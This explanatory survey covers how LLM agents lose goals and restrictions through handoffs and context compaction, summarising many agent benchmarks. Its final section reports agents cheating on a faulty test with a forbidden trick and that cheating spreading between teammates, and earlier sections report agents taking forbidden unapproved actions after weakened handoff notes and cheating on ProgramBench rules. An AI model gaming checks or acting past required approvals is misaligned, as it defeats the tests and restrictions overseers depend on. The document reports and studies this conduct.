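An agent may also abandon a goal because the goal is no longer in its context, for example when a summary of earlier work leaves out a rule. The remedy is to put the goal back. If the agent can still read and state its goal but acts against it, repeating the goal may not help.

Telling whether an agent forgot a goal or failed to act on it requires checking what was in the model's context when it made the mistake. In the stock-trading study, the instructions stayed in the context throughout, and several models identified the right goal but failed to pursue it, so forgetting is a poor explanation for their failure. Ding and colleagues similarly report that agents violated users' corrections most of the time, even when they had recalled them.

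*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides drift into two kinds. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, which is close to ordinary forgetting. In binding drift, the goal and the things it refers to are both present, but the model loses the connection between them. For example, the shop's agent might have both the goal of issuing a refund and the two orders in its context, yet refund the wrong order.

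Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can pursue one goal over a very long run. The agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. *ARE* (2025), an early report on Gaia2's software, explains that Vending-Bench's clock advances only when the agent acts, and that new events such as purchases arrive together each simulated morning. The agent can therefore think for any length of time without missing an event. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and scores the agent by its final bank balance.

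In the original study, every model had some runs that broke down, for instance because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, which suggests that lack of space was not the main cause. Choosing between the remaining explanations requires reading the log, because an agent that forgot its orders, priced its drinks badly or stopped trying to sell them could end the year with the same low bank balance.

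## Handing unfinished work to another agent or to a summary

Agents often have to continue work they did not start. A company may bring in a stronger model when a cheaper one gets stuck, or divide a long job among several agents. The new agent has only the information in the handoff and what it can look up. Resuming from a checkpoint can restore an agent's whole history, but a handoff usually condenses it into a note.

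Suppose a second agent takes over in the invented shop after the first has checked the customer's identity and paid the $80 refund. The note should cover the following:

| What has to survive | In the shop | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, and how certain they are | The customer passed the identity check; the second order has probably not shipped | The new agent promises an address change that is no longer possible |
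| Completed actions | The shop has refunded $80 on the first order | The customer gets a second refund |
| Remaining actions | Correct the address on the second order | The parcel goes to the old address |
| The goal and its limits | Both of the customer's requests, and the rule that refunds above $100 need approval | The new agent grants a $120 refund by itself |

The first row includes uncertainty because readers can mistake a written guess for a fact. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a shared workspace for teams of coding agents, with a handoff command that collects a similar list. The command also collects the reason the task exists, which the designers consider the easiest thing to lose. The note may suggest next steps, but the receiving agent can choose its own method.

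A single agent faces the same problem when its history outgrows its context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The scaffold then has a model summarise the work so far, removes the history and lets the agent continue from the summary. This process, called compaction, is in effect a handoff from the agent to itself, and the agent loses any information the summary leaves out.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced failed runs back to particular summaries. One agent was looking for a first name that two people shared. It had partly verified "Tom" and had yet to check "Declan" and "Brian". The summary listed only the last two, so the agent never returned to Tom, the right answer. Another agent had removed a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. Its summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent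 broke the code. About 90 per cent of the failures were omissions like the first.

Such errors are hard to detect once the summary has replaced the history, because an agent that follows a wrong summary still behaves consistently. Slipstream lets the agent continue with its full history while another process writes the summary. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains what the agent relied on in the meantime, usually over two to four steps, and the system repairs the summary if it doesn't. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points with two open-weight models. Such a short window can miss a fact that the agent needs only much later, though on coding tasks, 88 per cent of the summary errors that Chen and colleagues identified first showed up within three steps.

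### HSC-Bench: notes against the recent transcript

HSC-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark from *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tests models that take over from another agent. In 300 of its 1,039 tasks, the receiving model inherits a coding agent's first ten steps and has to name the files and lines of code relevant to a bug. The other 739 tasks are synthetic and test whether it can continue consistently with the earlier work:

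- In 205 conversation tasks, the user has made some choices and changed some facts, and the model has to report what currently holds.
- In 386 tool tasks, the model deals with an order that the previous agent may already have updated.
- In 148 file-work tasks, the model has to report the progress of an unfinished coding job.

Each of these 739 tasks has 8 to 17 yes-or-no criteria. The mean score is the average share of criteria a model meets, while the pass rate counts only tasks in which it meets all of them.

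GPT-5 did the earlier work, and six models took over from the same points. They received the full history, only the end of the transcript, or structured notes in which GPT-4.1 had listed the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The transcript ending and the notes had the same number of tokens, so length could not explain any advantage of the notes over the ending.

| Receiving model | Passed with transcript | Passed with notes | Passed with full history | Mean score, transcript → notes |
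|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% | 89.7 → 92.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% | 87.2 → 91.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% | 86.7 → 89.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 85.3 → 89.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% | 78.0 → 85.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% | 82.8 → 79.5 |

For GPT-5.4, the notes closed more than half of the gap between its results with the recent transcript and with the full history. But when the researchers gave it the correct current state, it passed 85.3 per cent of the tasks, so much of the difficulty lies in working out from a complete history what still holds and what remains to be done.

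Notes lowered Kimi K2's mean score even though it passed 67 more tasks with them. Its scores rose on conversations but fell by 9.4 points on tool tasks. A note that helps one model can evidently lower another's scores, so it makes sense to test notes with the model that will receive them.

The gains in pass rate are uncertain for two reasons. When the researchers also required the correct order status in one more field of the report, every model except GPT-5.4 did worse with the notes than with the transcript. These reversals ranged from 3.9 to 9.9 points, and four of the five could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 also wrote the tasks and helped select those that depended on earlier history, which guaranteed some advantage for conditions that preserve more of that history.

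HSC-Bench mostly measures what models report. In the file-work tasks, the receiving model never edits a file or runs a test, and the benchmark scores only its progress report. A model could describe the remaining bug perfectly and still be unable to fix it. The tool tasks also check actions. There, the notes raised the share of runs that correctly reported the completed actions from 77 to 87 per cent, but the share with at most one address update stayed at about 95 per cent. In 19 tasks, both the transcript and the notes clearly recorded that the address had already changed. Models working from the notes still changed it again in 2 of 114 runs, which is harmless for an address, but the same mistake with a refund would lose money.

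In the 300 coding tasks, all six models found relevant lines better with notes than with the recent transcript. On average, the transcript kept 13 per cent of the relevant file paths the first agent had come across, while the notes kept 93 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did best on these tasks, and GPT-5.4, which led on the other tasks, came fourth, so a company choosing a model to take over unfinished work would need to know which kind of work remains.

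A handoff can also affect how much work the next agent has to do, even when it hardly changes the result. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points and let other agents continue, in 2,172 runs altogether. Agents that received some account of the earlier work needed 43 to 59 per cent fewer events, such as commands and replies, than agents that received only the code. A benchmark that checks only the end state would not measure this difference.

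### Continuing a stronger or weaker model's work

In HSC-Bench, every model inherits work from GPT-5. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) varied which model did the earlier work. It paired a cheap model with a more capable one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. In nearly all of the study's 58,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, one model started a repair and the other was due to take over after a set number of steps. About 5 per cent of the first model's solo runs had finished by the earliest of the seven switch points, and about half had finished by the latest. The comparison left out runs that ended before the switch.

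The first model's code edits always remained in place. The second model received the full history of how the first had made them, a summary of that history by either model, or no account at all. The table gives the results for switching from the cheaper to the stronger model, averaged over the seven points.

| What the stronger model received | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
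|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Summary by the cheaper model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Nothing, after discarding the edits too | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| *Cheaper model alone* | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

With the full history, the stronger model closed less than half of the gap between the two models. For the Claude pair, discarding the work and starting again with the stronger model would have solved more tasks and cost less, even including the cost of the abandoned attempt. Ganz and colleagues reused the stronger model's solo results for the fresh start, so its solve rate is the same as the stronger model's by design.

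The history helped when the stronger model started and the cheaper one finished. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 81.0 per cent of tasks with the full history and 75.4 per cent with only the edited files. Haiku solved 65.6 and 60.9 per cent, respectively. The first model's reasoning seems to help the second if the first is stronger, and to get in the way if it is weaker.

This interpretation is less certain because a model that received the full history wasn't told that another model had written it, while a model that received only the files was told that a previous agent had worked on the task. The stronger model might have been more sceptical of the history if it had known this. The pattern also doesn't hold for all kinds of work. In conversations where the user's requirements arrived gradually, the stronger Claude model made up 86 per cent of the gap when given the full history, since it was the first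 to see the complete request. On web searches, GPT-5.6 Sol made up 96 per cent, though at a higher cost than starting again.

### Restrictions that turn into advice

A note can mention every relevant fact and still mislead. Suppose the shop owes its customer $120 and the first agent sees that a supervisor has to approve the refund. If the agent's note describes the approval as a formality to complete later, the second agent may pay the refund without it.

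Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with invented office tasks, such as sending a document to a supplier when the required security approval is missing. Each run had three stages:

1. A reviewer with access to the full policy identified the restriction. All 1,296 runs in the main experiment passed this stage.
2. A model wrote a handoff, such as a summary, a plan or a memory note.
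3. Another agent read the handoff, without the policy, and chose an action.

Sun and colleagues counted a restriction as weakened if the handoff omitted it, lost an essential part of it or made it sound optional. They then checked whether the last agent chose a forbidden action.

| Type of handoff | Restriction weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| States the restriction directly | 0% | 0% |
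| Summarises over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Leaves the unresolved approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fits the restriction into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cites an earlier case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarises but keeps a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summarising damaged nearly every restriction but led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the next agent. A benchmark that checked only the last action would therefore give a misleading measure of how well each method preserves restrictions.

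In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, varied their wording and had agents act on each version twice. With the original wording, the agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs. Adding the full restriction reduced this to zero. The full restriction stated that the agent must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do instead. Leaving out the instruction to stop led to a forbidden action in 7.0 per cent of runs, while leaving out any one of the other parts made no difference to the agents' actions.

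Telling the last agent to check for authorisation worked almost as well, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent. But this did not improve the handoff itself, so a third agent that received it without the same instruction could still take the forbidden action.

These percentages don't estimate how often restrictions weaken in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the handoffs to put pressure on them. The researchers also instructed the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. An agent that could read the policy, or a tool that refuses unapproved refunds, would be harder to mislead.

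### Observations that nobody understood yet

Sun and colleagues made sure that the reviewer had understood the restriction, but an agent in the middle of a job may see something important without recognizing it. The shop's first agent might notice that the customer's address has changed twice in a week and leave it out of the note because it seems unimportant. The next agent would then get a request for a third change without the history that could have suggested fraud.

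*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this kind of loss with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, but nothing on the screen explains this. A player has a limited number of moves per life and can earn up to five marks. Starting conditions vary between lives but the rules stay the same, so only knowledge of the rules is worth passing on.

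Every game's rules fit into 300 characters. All six models averaged at least 4.6 marks when given a note of that length written by the game's designer. Liu then compared two ways of learning the rules over eight lives. In the memory condition, one agent played all eight lives and kept its whole history. In the relay condition, eight agents played one life each and received only a 300-character note from the previous agent. The last two columns give the average marks over lives five to eight.

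| Model | No information | Relay | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 |

All six models learned less in the relay. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done by its fourth life.

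The relay differs from the memory condition in several ways at once, so Liu added two more chains to separate them. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives. In the other, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the agent that wrote the note could first read the complete record. If M, F, C and R are the average marks for memory, the full record, notes written from the record, and the ordinary relay, then:

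M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, it averaged 4.24 marks without a change of agent, 4.29 when a new agent received the full record, 3.47 when the record was summarised once, and 1.65 when each note was written from the previous one. Changing agents therefore did not lower the average, and summarising summaries accounted for 70 per cent of the total loss of 2.59 marks. Choosing the worst ten games exaggerates the problem. Over all 56 games the loss was 0.64 marks, but writing notes from the record still recovered 0.39 of that. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, repeated summarising accounted for only 40 per cent of the loss on its ten worst games.

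Liu's explanation is that notes record conclusions, while a rule that takes several lives to work out exists at first only as scattered observations. The writer leaves these out because they don't yet mean anything. The notes support this. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also did 89 per cent of the time, but the next note supplied a missing rule only 14 per cent of the time. Asking the writer to revise the old note, mark what it had verified or keep a list of open questions hardly helped. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the average on the ten games from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because it left room for raw observations.

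Liu found that changing agents did no harm, whereas Ganz and colleagues found that a stronger model did badly with a weaker one's history. The results may differ because Liu's successors were copies of the same model and received only a record of screens and actions, while the coding histories in the other study also contained the first model's reasoning, including its wrong turns. It may be safer to give a successor only a record of what happened than to include the earlier model's reasoning, though neither study tested this directly.

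The practical advice is to keep the full record outside the context window and write every new summary from it. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a related system that passes on up to 12,000 characters of summary and up to 12,000 more of evidence recovered from the history. Liu's games are small and artificial, so the loss may be much larger or smaller in real work.

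### What compaction keeps and what it drops

Scaffolds that compact repeatedly usually write each summary from the previous one and the latest steps, the method that did worst in Liu's games. But in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that compacting this way often made little difference to benchmark scores. They used one scaffold, OpenCode, on tasks from three demanding benchmarks: PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research; ProgramBench, where they rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation; and PostTrainBench, where they train a small language model.

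The first experiment varied how full the context could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, and at the highest, about once or twice. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same across settings. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench when it had to compact most often, but did not fall on ProgramBench. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

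The researchers also compared five ways of compacting, all at 160,000 tokens:

- the default, in which the agent's own model writes the summary;
- the default combined with deleting old tool results;
- the default with a copy of the full history in a file that the agent can open;
- removing the model's earlier reasoning before it writes the summary;
- having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary.

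None of the alternatives was clearly better than the default. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did using Haiku's summaries, while Opus 4.6 did about as well with either. Even the copy of the full history did not help. An agent has little reason to search the history if it doesn't know what it has forgotten.

Salle and colleagues think compaction does little harm on these benchmarks because the goal never changes and most of the progress is in files. An agent that has forgotten what it wrote can reread the file. But if a rule appears only in the user's first message and the summary leaves it out, the agent can no longer look it up.

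ProgramBench has three rules for the agent, which must not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything other than its own implementation. The prompt for the summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted about one rule on average. The average number missing rose to 1.9 by the tenth summary and 2.7 by the thirtieth. Some of that rise may come from a change in which models are represented, because Opus 4.6 compacted less often and rarely reached the later summaries.

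| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

A judge model counted the rules missing from the summaries. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Where they differed, the judge had usually been too lenient. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the experiment doesn't show that agents broke rules because they had lost them. An agent that is already cheating may have less reason to repeat the rule in a summary.

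The pattern also appears in real use. The researchers took 44 recorded coding sessions in which people gave instructions along the way, and checked whether the next summary kept each of 269 instructions. The summaries kept 81 per cent overall. They dropped only 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An earlier test, which Salle and colleagues cite, found that only about 17 per cent of users' constraints were kept. That test used mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows and simulated compaction by cutting the histories short.

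One remedy is to keep the user's original message in the context and summarise only what follows. That would have preserved the ProgramBench rules, but an instruction in a later message could still be lost unless the scaffold kept all the user's messages.

Even when the agent keeps the user's original message, a summary can cause problems by adding things. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction, and 21 of them require decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. The model that writes the summary therefore has to interpret the task again each time. In one AppWorld task, a user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The user's original words were still in the context, but the summary listed sending the movie list as the next step, so the agent sent every title, including ones the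 friend had not asked for.

Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from GPT-5.6 Luna and found that 67.7 per cent of the open to-dos had no source in any tool's output or in the previous summary. This figure overstates the problem, because they did not count the user's request as a source, so a to-do that correctly restated it would have counted as unsupported. Their analysis of failures is more persuasive. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a particular entry in the summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and tool outputs contradicted another three.

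One filter deletes unsupported entries from the summary before the agent sees it. In tests with two models on two benchmarks, it raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent.

Compaction clearly lowered the success rate in these tests. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 78.6 per cent of tasks in all three runs with its full history and 64.3 per cent with ordinary summaries. The average run peaked at only about 12,500 tokens, so nobody would normally have compacted it. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used to every kind of task.

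### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a team also inherit examples of how to behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments from November 2026 with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or report the faulty test.

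When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

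Cheating spread between agents even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, a reviewer model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But most agents cheated even after a warning when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

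Vaid also tested whether the habit survives a handoff to a new problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39 per cent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 per cent if its record had been empty. Short notes can apparently leave out bad habits as well as useful observations.

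A benchmark that starts every agent alone with an empty history would have rated GPT-5.6 Luna as mostly honest. An evaluator can sometimes expose its cheating without a live team by putting a recorded cheat into a single agent's context. Part of the effect came from the team instructions rather than from other agents' behavior. The instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

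Measuring how far cheating spreads requires many agents. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the code was labelled "accepted". The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and other kinds of misconduct may spread more or less easily.

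### What a handoff is worth

Shen's proposal for evaluating long runs also includes a handoff score. Any such score is hard to interpret without a comparison in which the new agent receives nothing. Liu recommends including this comparison and also measuring partial progress, because weaker models may rarely finish the task with or without a note.

In Liu's results, GPT-6 Luna averaged 2.13 marks with its full memory and 1.87 in the relay, while an agent with no information scored 1.25. Full memory therefore added 0.88 marks and the notes added 0.62, or about 70 per cent as much. Dividing the raw scores gives 88 per cent, which overstates the value of the notes because it includes marks an agent can score without them.

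Comparing a handoff with one that passes on only the edited files can reverse the judgement of whether it succeeded. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from Luna with the full history, it solved 67.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 58.7 per cent for Luna alone. But Sol solved 79.7 per cent when it received only the edited files. HSC-Bench's main comparison has no files-only condition, since every model receives at least the recent transcript.

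Giving the second agent "nothing" also needs a definition, because the first agent's changes to the world remain even if its notes do not. An agent that took over in the shop without a note could find the $80 refund in the order record and ask the customer what else they wanted. It might reach the same end state as an agent with a perfect note, though it might need to ask a few more questions. But if the first agent had seen the customer's address change twice that week and the shop kept only the latest address, the second agent might not be able to recover that history by asking.
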